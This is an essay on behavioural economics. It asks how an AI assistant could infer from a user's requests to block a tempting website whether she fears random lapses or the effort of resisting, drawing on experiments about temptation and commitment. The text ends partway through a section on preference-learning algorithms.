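The assistant could ask Ruth at noon what she would do if the site stayed open. Toussaert recommends collecting such predictions because only a person who fears random lapses will expect to give in some of the time. The assistant can ask this question and still hide the site.

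Ek and Samahita warn that people who are asked for a single expected figure may give the most likely one instead of the average. If Ruth lapses one afternoon in four and the assistant asks what she will do, "I'll write" is an honest answer, but it doesn't show the chance of a lapse. The assistant should instead ask how likely she is to give in.

A user's prediction about her own behavior is good evidence of why she made a request, because both rest on the same beliefs. It is weaker evidence of what would happen. If she misjudges herself, the request and the prediction will both reflect the mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the prediction is accurate.

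Ek and Samahita use predictions to do the subtraction in money. Their subjects transcribed blurry Greek letters while YouTube videos appeared on the screen, and could offer up to 100 cents to have the videos removed. A correct transcription paid 50 cents but had a one in two chance of counting, so it was worth 25 cents on average. If someone offers 40 cents and expects the videos to make them complete one fewer correct transcription, the remaining 15 cents is the psychological cost they expect, assuming they aren't averse to risk.

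That calculation may miss some of the effort. People can produce less because they watch videos, or because ignoring videos is distracting. Toussaert therefore compares the work of people who faced a temptation with the work of people who didn't. An assistant could similarly compare afternoons when Ruth wrote with the site open and afternoons when it was hidden. If resisting takes willpower, she may write fewer pages on the open afternoons, or rate those afternoons worse. On the lapse reading, the two sets of afternoons should not differ. The comparison is fair only if they were otherwise alike, and her ratings help only if she counts effort in them.

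Hesitation is harder to interpret. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people chose gift cards and could pick more than one option. Those who picked just one took an average of 5.8 seconds with two options available, 7.3 with three and 8.3 with four. People were slower when they picked several. So people can be slow because they have more to look at, or perhaps because they like several options about equally. Under the lapse reading, too, Ruth might pause because the report and the videos appeal to her almost equally that afternoon. The assistant would need a model of how struggling affects her speed before it could treat a pause as a sign of effort.

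### Losing the evidence by granting the request

Ruth's behaviour can distinguish the two readings only on afternoons when she wanted the site hidden but could still open it. A helpful assistant will never observe such an afternoon, because it hides the site each time she asks. The log then shows an afternoon of writing, which is expected under both readings. Afternoons when she doesn't ask can't replace the missing evidence, because those may be the afternoons when she feels little temptation.

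Toussaert describes the same difficulty for economists, who rarely see a person who prefers a smaller menu receive the larger one. She asks people which menus they want and then uses a random mechanism to decide which one they get, so some of those who wanted to avoid the temptation have to face it.

Ek and Samahita tie the chance of removing the videos to the price a subject offers. The computer draws a number from 1 to 100 and flips a coin. It removes the videos only if the coin allows it and the number is no higher than the offer. The subject then pays the number drawn, not the offer, so they gain nothing by understating what removal is worth to them. Even an offer of 100 cents succeeds only half the time. Of the 409 subjects, 383 worked with the videos present.

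People who offer more are more likely to have the videos removed, so those left facing them tend to be the ones who minded them less. Because the probabilities are known, Ek and Samahita can check whether this affects their results. They give more weight to underrepresented kinds of subject, and separately look only at subjects whose coin toss ruled out removal whatever they had offered. *Selective trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) develops a more general theory of experiments in which participants can influence their own chance of treatment.

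An assistant could use a simpler version. Ruth would agree in advance that the assistant will grant nine in ten of her requests to block the site, chosen at random, and leave the site open for the rest. She would still have reason to ask whenever she wants the site blocked, because a 90% chance of a block is better than none. The choice has to be random because if the assistant left the site open only on days when she seemed to be coping well, it would learn only about those days.

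We can calculate Ruth's expected loss beforehand. An open afternoon is worth 7 to her and a blocked one 10, so each refusal leaves her 3 worse off on average, or 0.3 per request. Over fifty requests she would have about five open afternoons, for a total expected loss of 15. That would mean two or three afternoons lost to videos on the lapse reading, or five afternoons of resisting on the willpower-cost reading. The expected total is the same either way, so she can decide whether to take part without knowing which reading is true.

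These figures leave out any annoyance at being refused. Ruth may also behave better than usual on an open afternoon because she knows the assistant is keeping a record.

### Evidence from other users

A company might prefer to leave Ruth alone and study users who already have the site open, but those users aren't a random sample. Some never asked for a block, and a platform may have decided what to show the others by guessing what they like.

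Comparing choices across menus can mislead when people's preferences affect which menus they see. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, imagines a delivery platform where half the customers prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The platform adds an expensive sushi place that nobody orders from, and shows it to nine in ten sushi lovers and one in ten pizza lovers. Among customers who see the new place, 90% order from the original sushi restaurant, compared with 10% of those who don't. Nobody's taste has changed, but the new place appears to have made the old one far more attractive. Wang proves that any pattern of choices could come from people with stable, consistent preferences if the menus they see depend on those preferences.

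The log becomes more useful if it also includes how often each menu appeared. In the example, each menu goes to half the customers. Of all customers, 5% saw the short menu and chose the original sushi restaurant over the pizzeria, and 45% saw the long menu and made the same choice. These groups add up to 50%, so half of all customers would order from the original sushi restaurant if everyone saw the short menu. If everyone saw the long menu, that share would be between 45% and 50%, so adding the new restaurant can't have increased it.

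The same method gives a much vaguer answer about blocking. Imagine 100 users, of whom 60 asked for a block and got one. Of the other 40, 10 watch videos and 30 work. If the site were open to everyone, those 10 would still watch and those 30 would still work, but the log doesn't show what the 60 blocked users would do. The share watching could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

Wang can recover the exact share of people who would choose each option from a menu by comparing several cities, under two assumptions. The platform must use the same rule for assigning menus in every city, and people who would choose the same thing from a menu must be equally likely to see it. The share of customers who see a menu and choose sushi from it is then the share who would choose sushi, multiplied by their chance of seeing the menu. Since the true shares must add up to 1, each city provides an equation.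 In one city, 5% of customers see the short menu and choose sushi, and 45% see it and choose pizza. In a second city, the figures are 6% and 36%. The only solution is that sushi lovers see the short menu one time in ten and pizza lovers nine times in ten. In the second city, 60% would therefore choose sushi, which is 6% divided by one tenth. The method needs at least as many cities as there are options on the menu, and tastes must differ enough between the cities.

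Blocking on request violates the second assumption. A user who feels no temptation and a user who resists with effort would both work with the site open, but only the second asks to have it hidden. Comparing cities therefore won't show what the users who asked would have done with the site open. Refusing some requests at random would show this, if the users had agreed to it. If 6 of the 60 kept the site and 3 of them watched videos, the best guess for all 100 users would be 40%, although a sample of six makes that estimate imprecise.

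## What people do when the option they wanted removed stays

Economists have run experiments in which some people who ask for an option to be removed still have it. Toussaert ran one with 120 people at New York University who, like Ruth, had a dull job to do and something more entertaining available.

### A dull task and a tempting story

Each subject first wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter read it in front of the group and looked surprised. Subjects then learned that for up to an hour they would watch a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, the computer would prompt them for the last number they had seen, and each correct answer would earn $2. Anyone who read the winning story would earn money on only four of the five answers.

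Toussaert used a story as the temptation because subjects had little chance of hearing it anywhere else. Watching videos and browsing the web are less tempting in a laboratory, since people can do both after they leave.

Before starting, subjects ranked three menus. The first removed the story, the second let them decide during the task whether to see it, and the third showed it to them regardless and cut their pay. Half the time, the computer gave subjects the second menu however they had ranked it. Otherwise, it drew one of the three at random, with better odds for menus they had ranked higher.

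Subjects also stated what they would give up to get a menu instead of the one they ranked just below it. Some answered in money (up to 50 cents) and others in extra minutes of the task (up to ten). Finally, they could earn $2 by guessing what someone with the same ranking would do if given the choice. Toussaert didn't pay them for predicting their own behaviour, because that would have given them a reason to make the prediction come true.

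She calls people self-control types if they most prefer having the story removed, then being free to choose, and last being required to read it. The label is a little premature, since someone who expects to give in sometimes would rank the menus the same way.

| Ranking | Share of subjects | Share on the strict count | Read the story when given the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, then choice, then story (self-control types) | 35.8% | 23.3% | 1 of 27 |
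| Removal first, choice and story level (certain giving-in) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 of 2 |
| Choice first (preference for flexibility) | 34.2% | About 17% | 5 of 33 |
| Removal and choice level, story last (no temptation) | 9.2% | 30.0% | 1 of 8 |
| Any other | 18.3% | About 27% | 9 of 17 |

The strict count treats two menus as equally good if the subject would give up nothing to get one instead of the other. The last column uses the original rankings. One of the 13 possible rankings is the self-control type, so if people had answered at random, about 8% would have been self-control types.

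Of the 43 self-control types, 27 faced the choice, and one of them read the story (one of 16 on the strict count). Among the other subjects who faced the choice, 25% read it (21% on the strict count). The self-control types had also predicted their group's behavior well, as only one of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story.

Almost no one fit Strotz's original model, which predicts that tempted people are certain to give in. Three people gave the ranking that matches the model, and none of them guessed that someone like them would read the story.

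About a third of subjects ranked the open choice first, but the share halved once Toussaert accounted for what they would give up for it. Most of those who got the choice never used it. Some explained they hadn't made up their minds yet. An assistant whose user asks to keep an option shouldn't assume the user will take it.

### How many lapses the payments imply

The payments let us put a number on the lapse reading. On average, the self-control types would give up 14 cents to have the story removed instead of facing the choice. They would give up 31 cents to face the choice instead of having to read the story. The two payments add up to 45 cents, which is the gap in u between not reading the story and reading it. The lapse-probability rule then gives the chance of giving in:

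**14 ÷ (14 + 31) = 31%**

If each of the 27 people who faced the choice had an independent 31% chance of reading the story, we would expect about eight to read it. Only one did, and a result this low would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. If the willpower-cost explanation were right, nobody would have read the story, which is much closer to what happened.

However, the 31% is a rough figure, because average payments don't necessarily give the average chance of lapsing. Suppose one person offers nothing for removal and 50 cents to avoid the compulsory story, while another offers 28 cents for removal and 12 cents to avoid the story. Their payments average 14 cents and 31 cents, and their implied lapse rates are 0% and 70%, an average of 35%. If the two people swapped their offers to avoid the story, the average payments would stay the same but the average lapse rate would fall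 to 18%.

The offers are also hard to compare because 53 of the 120 subjects stated theirs in minutes. Toussaert converted these to cents on a scale that counts ten minutes as 50 cents, but someone willing to work ten more minutes might not have given up 50 cents.

The ceiling of 50 cents matters most. Reading the story could cost a subject $2 in pay, so some may have been willing to pay much more than 50 cents to avoid it. Since the average offer was 31 cents, at most 62% of the self-control types can have reached the ceiling. If all of these would have paid $2 and the others nothing, the average would be $1.24, the gap in u would be $1.38, and the implied lapse rate would fall to 10%. We would then expect about three readers among the 27, and seeing only one would not be surprising. A higher ceiling might also have raised the offers for removal, since eight of the 43 reached the limit there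 too, and that would push the implied lapse rate back up.

We can also find the cost of effort by subtraction, as with Ruth's requests and log. If the gap is 45 cents, lapses at the observed rate of 1 in 27 account for less than 2 of the 14 cents, leaving more than 12 for effort. If the gap is $1.38, they account for about 5, leaving about 9. But 27 people are too few to measure the lapse rate well. Even if the true rate were 16%, an experiment of this size would have one reader or none about one time in twenty.

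### Who paid, and who did worse at the task

Comparing the self-control types with each other may be a better test of the lapse interpretation. If they wanted the story removed only because they might read it, those who doubted themselves more should have offered more to remove it. Toussaert found no sign of this. Those who called themselves "very unlikely" to read the story offered 15 cents on average, and the rest offered 13.

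Curiosity predicted the offers much better. People with at least some interest in the story offered 20 cents to remove it, while the rest offered 7 cents. Among people with similar interest, the more confident ones offered more, if anything. We would expect this if a more interesting story takes more effort to ignore. But the comparison involves only 43 people, and some may have been reluctant to admit doubts about themselves.

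Subjects also did worse at the task when the story was available. Of those whose story was removed, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with the open choice. Menus weren't assigned purely at random, because a subject's ranking affected the odds of getting each one. After adjusting for this, Toussaert still found a difference of 19 percentage points, but it was only marginally significant.

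Some of the people with the open choice did worse because they were reading, so this difference alone doesn't establish that resisting took effort. But on three of the four measures, the loss was clear among people for whom reading would have gone against their own earlier prediction or preference, and these people seldom read the story. They were also more likely to report that the story had been on their minds. An assistant could easily miss this kind of loss. Ruth would have written a worse report, but her log would show that she never opened the site.

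### Information that people would rather not have

*Temptation to Consume Information* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2023) used the same three kinds of menu with 662 people online. After a short task, participants could take a $4 bonus. For 15% of them, taking it would reduce a donation to charity by $15, but participants didn't know whether they were in this group. About nine in ten took the bonus.

In a second session, a day or two later, people could open a virtual envelope to find out whether their choice had affected the donation. Opening it cost between 25 cents and $1, and nothing they learned could change the outcome. In the first session, they had ranked three menus: no envelope, an envelope they could choose to open, and an envelope that would open automatically.

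To discourage people from inventing preferences, Roy-Chowdhury made them do a small chore for each menu they wanted to rank above another. Even so, 49% ranked removal above both the choice and the automatic opening. That total includes 38% who gave the same ranking as Toussaert's self-control types and 11% who ranked the choice equal to the automatic opening.

Half the participants got the choice regardless of their ranking. Of the 134 among them who had wanted the envelope removed, four (3%) paid to open it.

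The 11% gave the ranking that implies they would certainly give in, yet 27 of the 29 who faced the choice left the envelope closed. Roy-Chowdhury suggests that some of them expected to resist, but with so much difficulty that having the choice seemed barely better than the automatic opening. They may not have thought the difference worth doing a chore for. An assistant that sees a user treat two menus as equal should therefore be careful about concluding that the user is certain to lapse.

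Those with the self-control ranking offered an average of 9 cents to keep removal as their first choice. This is hard to explain by lapses alone. The offer only raised the chance of removal from 10% to 40%, so certain removal was worth about 30 cents to anyone who took the odds into account. Two of the 105 people with this ranking who faced the choice opened the envelope. If they expected to lapse at that rate, opening it would have to be about $16 worse than leaving it closed. At a lapse rate of 6%, about the highest plausible rate given two in 105, the difference would still have to be $5. But few people do this sort of arithmetic over a few cents, and people could also have made these offers if they greatly overestimated their chance of lapsing.

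In about half of the comments about why they wanted the envelope removed, participants alluded to the discomfort of having the option. One person wrote, "I'd rather not know and not have to make the decision." In the other half, participants seemed to fear that they would open it. The two concerns are often hard to tell apart, and people could easily have both.

### What a long pause means

Roy-Chowdhury also recorded how long people spent on the page where they decided about the envelope, as a measure of how hard self-control was. People with the self-control ranking took 13 seconds on average, while those who had ranked having the choice equal to automatic opening took 18. Across both groups, offers for removal, made at least a day earlier, were about 70% higher for each extra ten seconds people spent on the page. The relationship levelled off among the slowest.

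The extra seconds may reflect a struggle, but a near-tie between two options can also cause a pause. On the lapse reading, someone who often faces near-ties will sometimes give in, and if they know this about themselves, they will pay more in advance to have the option removed. So the lapse reading can also explain the link between payments and pauses.

The willpower-cost reading also predicts near-ties. If the v of Ruth's videos rises from 3 to 5, her cost of resisting rises by the same amount, but the report's lead in u + v shrinks from 3 to 1. The decision gets closer as the cost rises, until she gives in. A later version of the paper is a chapter in a 2024 Cambridge thesis, *Empirical Tests of Non-standard Preferences for Beliefs and Information*. This version adds a theoretical argument that response time rises with the cost of self-control as long as the person can resist. That justifies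 using pauses to measure effort if we already know that effort is involved, but it doesn't rule out lapses.

People's choices after a long pause are more informative. If near-ties could go either way, many slow deciders should have opened the envelope. Roy-Chowdhury finds that slower people were more likely to open it, but that result rests on the four people who did. The group that averaged 18 seconds nearly always left it closed, which seems to fit effort somewhat better than lapses.

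Even so, an assistant couldn't recognise effort from the length of a pause. People who had been indifferent between all three menus took 17.5 seconds on average, and the group that supposedly struggled most took 18. People who had ranked having the choice first and had no preference between the other two menus took the longest, averaging 26 seconds, probably just because they had not decided yet.

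### Desires in everyday life

In both experiments, the researchers designed the temptation. But in *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies of everyday desires, in which 559 people made 32,049 reports as they went about their days. People rated how much a desire conflicted with a personal goal and how far they acted on it. They also filled in a standard questionnaire about their general self-control.

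People who scored high on self-control reported weaker conflicts between their desires and their goals. But when a desire did conflict with a goal, they acted on it about as much as everyone else. They differed more from others when there was no conflict, because they then indulged themselves more. This last finding is less certain because it was weaker and not statistically significant in the two datasets Wenzel and colleagues used to check it.

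A user who rarely gives in may feel little temptation rather than be good at resisting it. Their habits may be the reason, or they may plan ahead to avoid temptation. Hiding the site from such a user would save them little effort. We can't tell from the data how much effort these people spent or whether they would have wanted the tempting options removed.

In the reports, acting on a desire also went with feeling better at that moment, though less strongly when the desire conflicted with a goal. Mood can therefore be a misleading guide. If the assistant asked Ruth how she felt halfway through a video, she might well say that she felt good, but that wouldn't show that she was wrong to ask for the block at noon.

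These are correlations between self-reports. Wenzel and colleagues also suspect that people with very low self-control are underrepresented, because participants had to answer the questions reliably.

### Longer afternoons and stronger temptations

The low lapse rates come from mild temptations and brief exposure. Toussaert's subjects made all their decisions within two hours and had no other distractions. The task lasted 45 minutes, and she thinks it may have been too short or too absorbing for many people to give in. Ruth's afternoon lasts six hours, eight times as long as the task. If one person in 27 gives in during each 45 minutes, about a quarter will have given in by the end of the afternoon, even if resisting never gets harder.

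Ek and Samahita's experiment is closer to Ruth's situation because it used YouTube videos. About 40% of their subjects would pay something to remove the videos, and most of those who had to work with the videos available resisted them. But the temptation lasted only 15 minutes.

Resisting may well get harder with repetition. In *Temptation and commitment in the laboratory*, Houser, Schunk and colleagues (2018) repeatedly offered people an immediate benefit that would substantially reduce their total earnings if they took it. Subjects could pay to remove the offer. Most of those who paid or gave in did so at the first opportunity, but some held out for a while. Houser and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that self-control becomes harder with use.

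A constant chance of lapsing could also explain why some people gave in late. It is harder to explain why someone who knew that chance would pay late to have the offer removed, since removal is worth most at the start, when all the temptation is still to come. People who paid late may have found resisting more tiring than they expected, or learned that they were more likely to lapse than they had thought. Toussaert notes that psychologists disagree about whether willpower runs down with use.

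In five studies, Raio and Glimcher (2021) measured the cost of self-control by what people would pay to avoid a temptation. The cost appeared to change with stress, incentives and the strength of the temptation. Ruth's offer on a quiet day may therefore be a poor guide to what removal is worth to her before a deadline.

Several field studies have found more reversals and more mistaken predictions than Toussaert did. People in those studies waited longer between planning and choosing, and many things could interfere in the meantime. She suggests that models in which self-control takes effort may suit familiar situations with short delays, while models in which people lapse at random, and only partly foresee it, may suit less predictable ones. If so, the right reading could differ between two requests from the same user. Ruth might ask to hide a site for the afternoon mainly because resisting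 it takes effort, and ask to block it for the next three months mainly because she expects some lapses.

Neither menu experiment involved an addiction. Reading the story cost a participant at most $2 in pay, and opening the envelope cost at most $1. Wenzel and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to addiction or dieting. An assistant can infer very little from the 97% of people who left an unwanted envelope closed about what a user who is trying to quit gambling will do if a betting site stays open.

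## When a request, or its absence, misleads

Dekel and Lipman's equivalence applies to someone who foresees their own behaviour and has settled views about what is best for them. Many users do not meet both conditions. Some never ask for a block that would help them, and others ask for one that does them little good.

### Users who don't foresee giving in

Suppose the videos will tempt Ruth with a strength of v = 7 this afternoon, but at noon she expects them not to tempt her at all, so she doesn't ask for a block. She watches videos until six. A block would have been worth 6 to her, but an assistant that assumes she would have asked for any worthwhile block will infer that it was worth nothing.

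*Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) proposes a way to measure such mistakes. The assistant offers Ruth gambles like the earlier coin toss, varying the chance of being locked into writing until she finds the gamble as good as leaving the site open. On the lapse reading, the chance she settles on is how often she expects to write, and her naivety is that chance minus how often she actually writes. If she settles on 50% but writes on only 20% of afternoons, her naivety is 30 percentage points.

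Le Yaouanq tested the method on forgetfulness, since nobody wants to forget to collect money. Each day for ten days, participants could earn a prize by remembering to log in to a website. Their choices beforehand showed what fixed chance of winning the prize they considered as good as having to remember. By this measure, 56% were naive, 29% judged themselves correctly and 15% were too pessimistic. These shares may not apply to video sites, because people may be better or worse at predicting temptation than at predicting their memory.

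If Ruth is naive by this test, she is naive on both readings. When resisting takes effort, part of the loss she expects is effort, so she must expect to write on more than 50% of afternoons, and she is even more overoptimistic than the test suggests. Other results depend on the reading. If she writes on 80% of afternoons, she may have been too pessimistic, or she may have predicted her choices correctly and disliked the effort. If she writes on exactly half, she may be a lapser who predicted her choices correctly, or she may have expected to resist every time and often failed. Cases like this help explain why Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020) conclude in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control* that no single definition of naivety can work once both self-control and random choice are possible.

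Mistakes about effort are harder to detect. If Ruth expects the videos to have a v of 1 and it is actually 5, she will still write, as predicted, but with an effort of 5 instead of 1. With only these two options, she would count as sophisticated under Ahn and colleagues' definition, which compares expected choices with actual ones.

Partly naive users, who underestimate their temptation, may ask for a lock that is too weak. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Of those who opened an account, 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low. An assistant that infers a mild temptation from a weak lock would underestimate the temptation too.

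Naivety also distorts the estimate of effort, which the assistant gets by subtracting the harm from lapses from the value the user places on a block. Suppose a block is really worth 3 to Ruth, half because it prevents lapses and half because it spares her the effort of resisting, but at noon she values it at only 1.5. If the log shows her lapsing one afternoon in four, lapses account for the whole 1.5, and the assistant will conclude that resisting takes her no effort. Trusting a naive user's requests therefore favours explaining them by lapses rather than effort.

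### Doubts at the moment of asking

Some users know they need a block but don't ask for it when the time comes. Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, describe a compulsive gambler who thinks seeing a film is better than gambling heavily. When deciding where to go, she tells herself that a little recreational gambling is fine, or that she can easily resist, so she goes to the casino and gives in.

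Their model adds a stage before the choice of menu, when the person is still resolute and foresees all this. For Ruth, that might be Sunday evening. By noon on Monday, her choice can depend not only on what a menu is really worth but also on how tempting its most tempting option is and how good its best option is, even if she won't choose that best option. The table gives all three equal weight and assumes the videos have a v of 7, so she will watch them if she can.

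| Menu | Real value | Temptation | Good intentions | Total at noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Report and videos | 4 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| Videos only | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 |

Ruth leaves the site open because she could still write the report, and then she watches videos. She still prefers the report, since she would choose it if she had to commit at noon to one or the other. The Gul-Pesendorfer and random Strotz models can't explain why she leaves the site open, because in both models someone who is certain to watch the videos gains nothing from keeping the report on the menu.

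An assistant that asks only at noon will underestimate what a block is worth to a user with weak resolve, just as it would with a naive user. It could tell the two apart by asking on Sunday, when only the user with weak resolve would want the block. A user's silence on Monday fits both explanations equally well, since she may have doubted that videos were a bad idea or underestimated the effort of resisting them.

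### Users who may need the option

A user may also stay silent because the option is sometimes useful. Kreps's theory of preference for flexibility rests on monotonicity, the condition that adding options never makes a menu worse. Someone whose preferences meet this condition behaves as if unsure which of several tastes they will later have, and values a menu by averaging the value of its best option under each taste.

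Dekel and colleagues start from a formula that allows for both flexibility and temptation. It adds the value of the menu's best option under each possible later taste, then subtracts the pull of the most tempting option under each possible temptation. The Gul-Pesendorfer model has one positive term, u + v, and one negative term, v. Kreps's theory has only positive terms. But a person who always wants the larger menu may still feel temptation, if flexibility matters more to them.

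Suppose Ruth gets stuck one afternoon in five and needs a tutorial from the site. On those afternoons, having the tutorial is worth 10 and struggling without it is worth 6. On the other afternoons, the usual values of 10 and 4 apply, and she lapses a quarter of the time.

- Lapses cost her 0.8 × 0.25 × 6 = 1.2 on average if the site stays open.
- Tutorials gain her 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.
- A block is therefore worth 0.4, and she asks for one.

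If she got stuck three afternoons in ten, she would lose 1.05 from lapses and gain 1.2 from tutorials, so she would not ask for a block. She would still lose more than one afternoon in six to videos. A learner that ignores flexibility underestimates her temptation in both cases.

Her request alone favours neither reading. If she always resisted, with an effort of 1.5 on ordinary afternoons, a block would still be worth 0.4. But the assistant can go wrong when it adds the log. It would see her open the site one afternoon in five, always for a tutorial, and might count these visits as lapses. The supposed lapses would seem to explain more than the whole value of the block, leaving nothing for effort to explain, so the assistant would favour the lapse reading even though she never lapses.

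Flexibility can also make an accurate user look naive. If Ruth does lapse a quarter of the time on ordinary afternoons, she would value the open site as much as a lottery with a 90% chance of locking her into writing. Yet she writes without visiting the site on only 60% of afternoons. Le Yaouanq warns of this problem and gives the example of someone who skips the gym sometimes from laziness and sometimes from illness. If the experimenter can observe the reason, they can treat the two situations separately. An assistant could ask Ruth at noon whether she is stuck, but that won't help if she finds out only at three o'clock, when the videos are also tempting her.

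### Guilt about the option left behind

Set betweenness implies that a menu with both the report and the videos can't be worse than the videos alone. But someone who would feel guilty about choosing the videos over the report might prefer a menu with only the videos. *A Model of Guilt and Temptation* drops the condition and extends the Gul-Pesendorfer model so that guilt makes a person worse off when their choice falls short of what they think they should do.

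Suppose the videos have a v of 9, and guilt leaves Ruth 2 worse off when she watches them but could have written. Resisting would leave her with 10 − 9 = 1 and giving in leaves her with 4 − 2 = 2, so she gives in. She would have been better off if the videos had been her only option. Hiding the site is now worth 10 − 2 = 8 to her, which is more than the gap in u. An assistant that sees her give in every time would attribute 6 of the 8 to lapses and the other 2 to willpower, although she never exerts any. Guilt of this kind makes a block look like evidence for the willpower-cost reading.

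Guilt can also lead people to remove the better option. Noor and Ren (2022), in *Temptation and Guilt*, imagine a workaholic who thinks she should spend the evening with friends and family but is tempted to work. She turns off her message notifications so that she can work without feeling guilty. Someone who wants to work and finds messages distracting would make the same request. On either reading, a learner that takes the workaholic's request at face value will get her u backwards, because both readings assume that people remove only what they think is worse.

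Noor and Ren treat avoiding guilt as itself a temptation. A person who crosses the road to avoid a charity collector may feel guilty about crossing, which suggests that they don't really approve of it. In an experiment by DellaVigna and colleagues, some people used a "do not disturb" option to avoid being asked for donations, and the researchers concluded that the fundraising visits made potential donors worse off. Noor and Ren reply that the visits might have helped people live up to their own standards, though they leave open which account is right.

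A person's real standards may show more clearly in choices about the distant future. A workaholic may turn off notifications tonight to keep working, but make plans with friends for next month that force her to stop. An assistant could give more weight to requests made well in advance. This assumes that temptation and guilt fade when a choice is far off, which is plausible but may not be true of everyone.

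### Requests made by mistake or to please

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested whether requests for commitment reflect self-control problems. They offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least a given number of times in four weeks. A standard chooser has no reason to accept the condition, but many members did. The researchers also offered a contract that paid $80 only if members visited fewer times than that.

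| Threshold | Share accepting the contract for more visits |
|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% |
| 12 visits | 49% |
| 16 visits | 32% |

Between 27% and 34% accepted the contracts for fewer visits. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted the opposite contract at the same threshold, and people who accepted one kind were more likely to accept the other. It is hard to see how both choices could help the same person with self-control.

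Carrera and colleagues consider more innocent explanations. Participants don't seem to have confused the contracts, since those who expected to go often thought they were likely to meet the contracts for more visits and unlikely to meet those for fewer. Demand for the contracts for fewer visits fell only from 31% to 30% when the analysis left out people who failed attention or comprehension checks or chose an obviously worse payment. The best explanation seems to be that people misjudge what such contracts are worth, or like to say yes. Social pressure may matter for assistants too. Le Yaouanq cites a field experiment by Exley and Naecker in which demand for commitment was higher when people chose in public.

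When few people want something, even unbiased mistakes make demand look higher than it is. In an example from Carrera and colleagues, if 5% of people want an option and 10% of all choices are mistakes, 14% of people choose the option, but only about a third of them want it.

Carrera and colleagues also measured perceived self-control problems by how much people valued being paid for each visit. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would pay more than that, they presumably value the push to go. People who valued the push more were barely more likely to accept a contract for more visits, or to accept that contract while rejecting one for fewer visits. An assistant therefore can't rely on a trick question, such as offering to hide Ruth's report, to pick out the sincere requests.

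Making people more aware of their weakness reduced demand for the contracts. Participants expected to make 11.5 visits in four weeks without any incentive but made 7.2. A graph of their past visits didn't change their expectations, but a stronger version did. It also asked them to estimate their past average and told them that earlier participants had been overoptimistic. This version lowered acceptance of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points, probably because people saw that they might miss the target and lose $80. Gibson, reporting on another experiment, is more hopeful that personalised information about past choices can reduce procrastination.

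A user who refuses a penalty may therefore expect to lapse despite it. Ruth's block is different, because she can't lapse and then have to pay. The gym results give more reason for caution about fines and forfeits than about removing an option outright.

Mistaken requests make an assistant overestimate how much users want blocks, and they also favour the reading that users want blocks because resisting takes willpower. A user who asks for a block by mistake and finds the site open will often ignore it, because it never tempted them. The assistant sees a request and no lapse, as it would if the user had resisted with effort. Some subjects in the menu experiments may have made such mistakes, but that doesn't explain why Toussaert's more curious subjects offered more to have the story removed.

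People may also commit themselves for reasons that neither reading covers. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to larger rewards that required effort or waiting. A model of people trying to increase their motivation fitted their decisions better than one of people expecting their willpower to fail.

### What happens when a block has a price

Charging for a block may not be an easy way to screen out careless requests, because even a small price can substantially reduce demand. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) offered people scheduling real work a way to restrict their later choices. According to Carrera and colleagues, demand fell substantially once there was a small price. Casari's experiment had a similar result, but Carrera and colleagues note that Schilbach's study of drinking found no such fall.

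A sharp fall in demand once a restriction has a price doesn't show that the free requests were meaningless. Some people may have been indifferent, or expected to follow their plan anyway. Others may have wanted the restriction a little, but not enough to pay for it. Small mistakes could produce the same pattern if almost everyone values the restriction at close to zero. If people make large mistakes, some will pay for restrictions they don't need, and demand will fall more gradually.

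A learner will overestimate temptation if it treats every free request as a strong wish, and it will miss people with modest but real problems if it counts only paid requests. Toussaert's self-control types offered an average of 14 cents to remove the story, so a 25-cent fee would probably have deterred most of them. Naive users are especially likely to refuse to pay, because they underestimate the value of what they would be buying. The price doesn't help distinguish the two readings, since a block is worth the same to Ruth on both.

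## What preference-learning algorithms assume about temptation

An assistant that learns from Ruth's behaviour needs a model of how she comes to act against her own judgement. Computer scientists have written several, most of which include giving in to temptation but leave out the effort of resisting it. These models therefore assume the lapse reading before the assistant has seen any data.

### A detour around the donut shop

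Evans and colleagues built an early preference learner that allows for temptation. In their examples, people walk through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. The learner uses their routes to calculate how probable different descriptions of each walker are. A description covers what the person likes, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own lapses, and how noisy their choices are.

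These algorithms model temptation as hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. This fraction falls steeply at first and then flattens as d grows, so preferences can reverse as a reward gets close, as they did in Casari's experiment.

Two of the walkers, Alice and Beth, think the vegetarian café is better than the donut shop, but the shortest route to the café passes a donut shop. Alice is naive, so she takes that route and stops for a donut. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees that she would stop too and takes a longer route.

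To see what drives the detour, suppose the café is worth 10, a donut is worth 4, and k is 1. The shop is four steps from the start, and the café is six steps away by the short route and eight by the long one.

| Seen from | Donut | Café by the short route | Café by the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 4/5 = 0.80 | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10/9 = 1.11 |
| The shop door | 4 | 10/3 = 3.33 | |

Beth would choose the donut if she were at the door. She therefore knows that the short route ends in a donut, which is worth 0.80 to her at the start, so she prefers the long route, which is worth 1.11.

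If a donut were worth only 3, Beth would prefer the café even at the shop door. She would take the short route, since walking past the shop carries no penalty in this model. Because of choice noise, she doesn't always pick the better option, and she knows she might sometimes give in at the door. But the long route becomes the better plan only if the chance of that is above 38%. So unless the detour is itself a random error, it means that she expected to give in fairly often.

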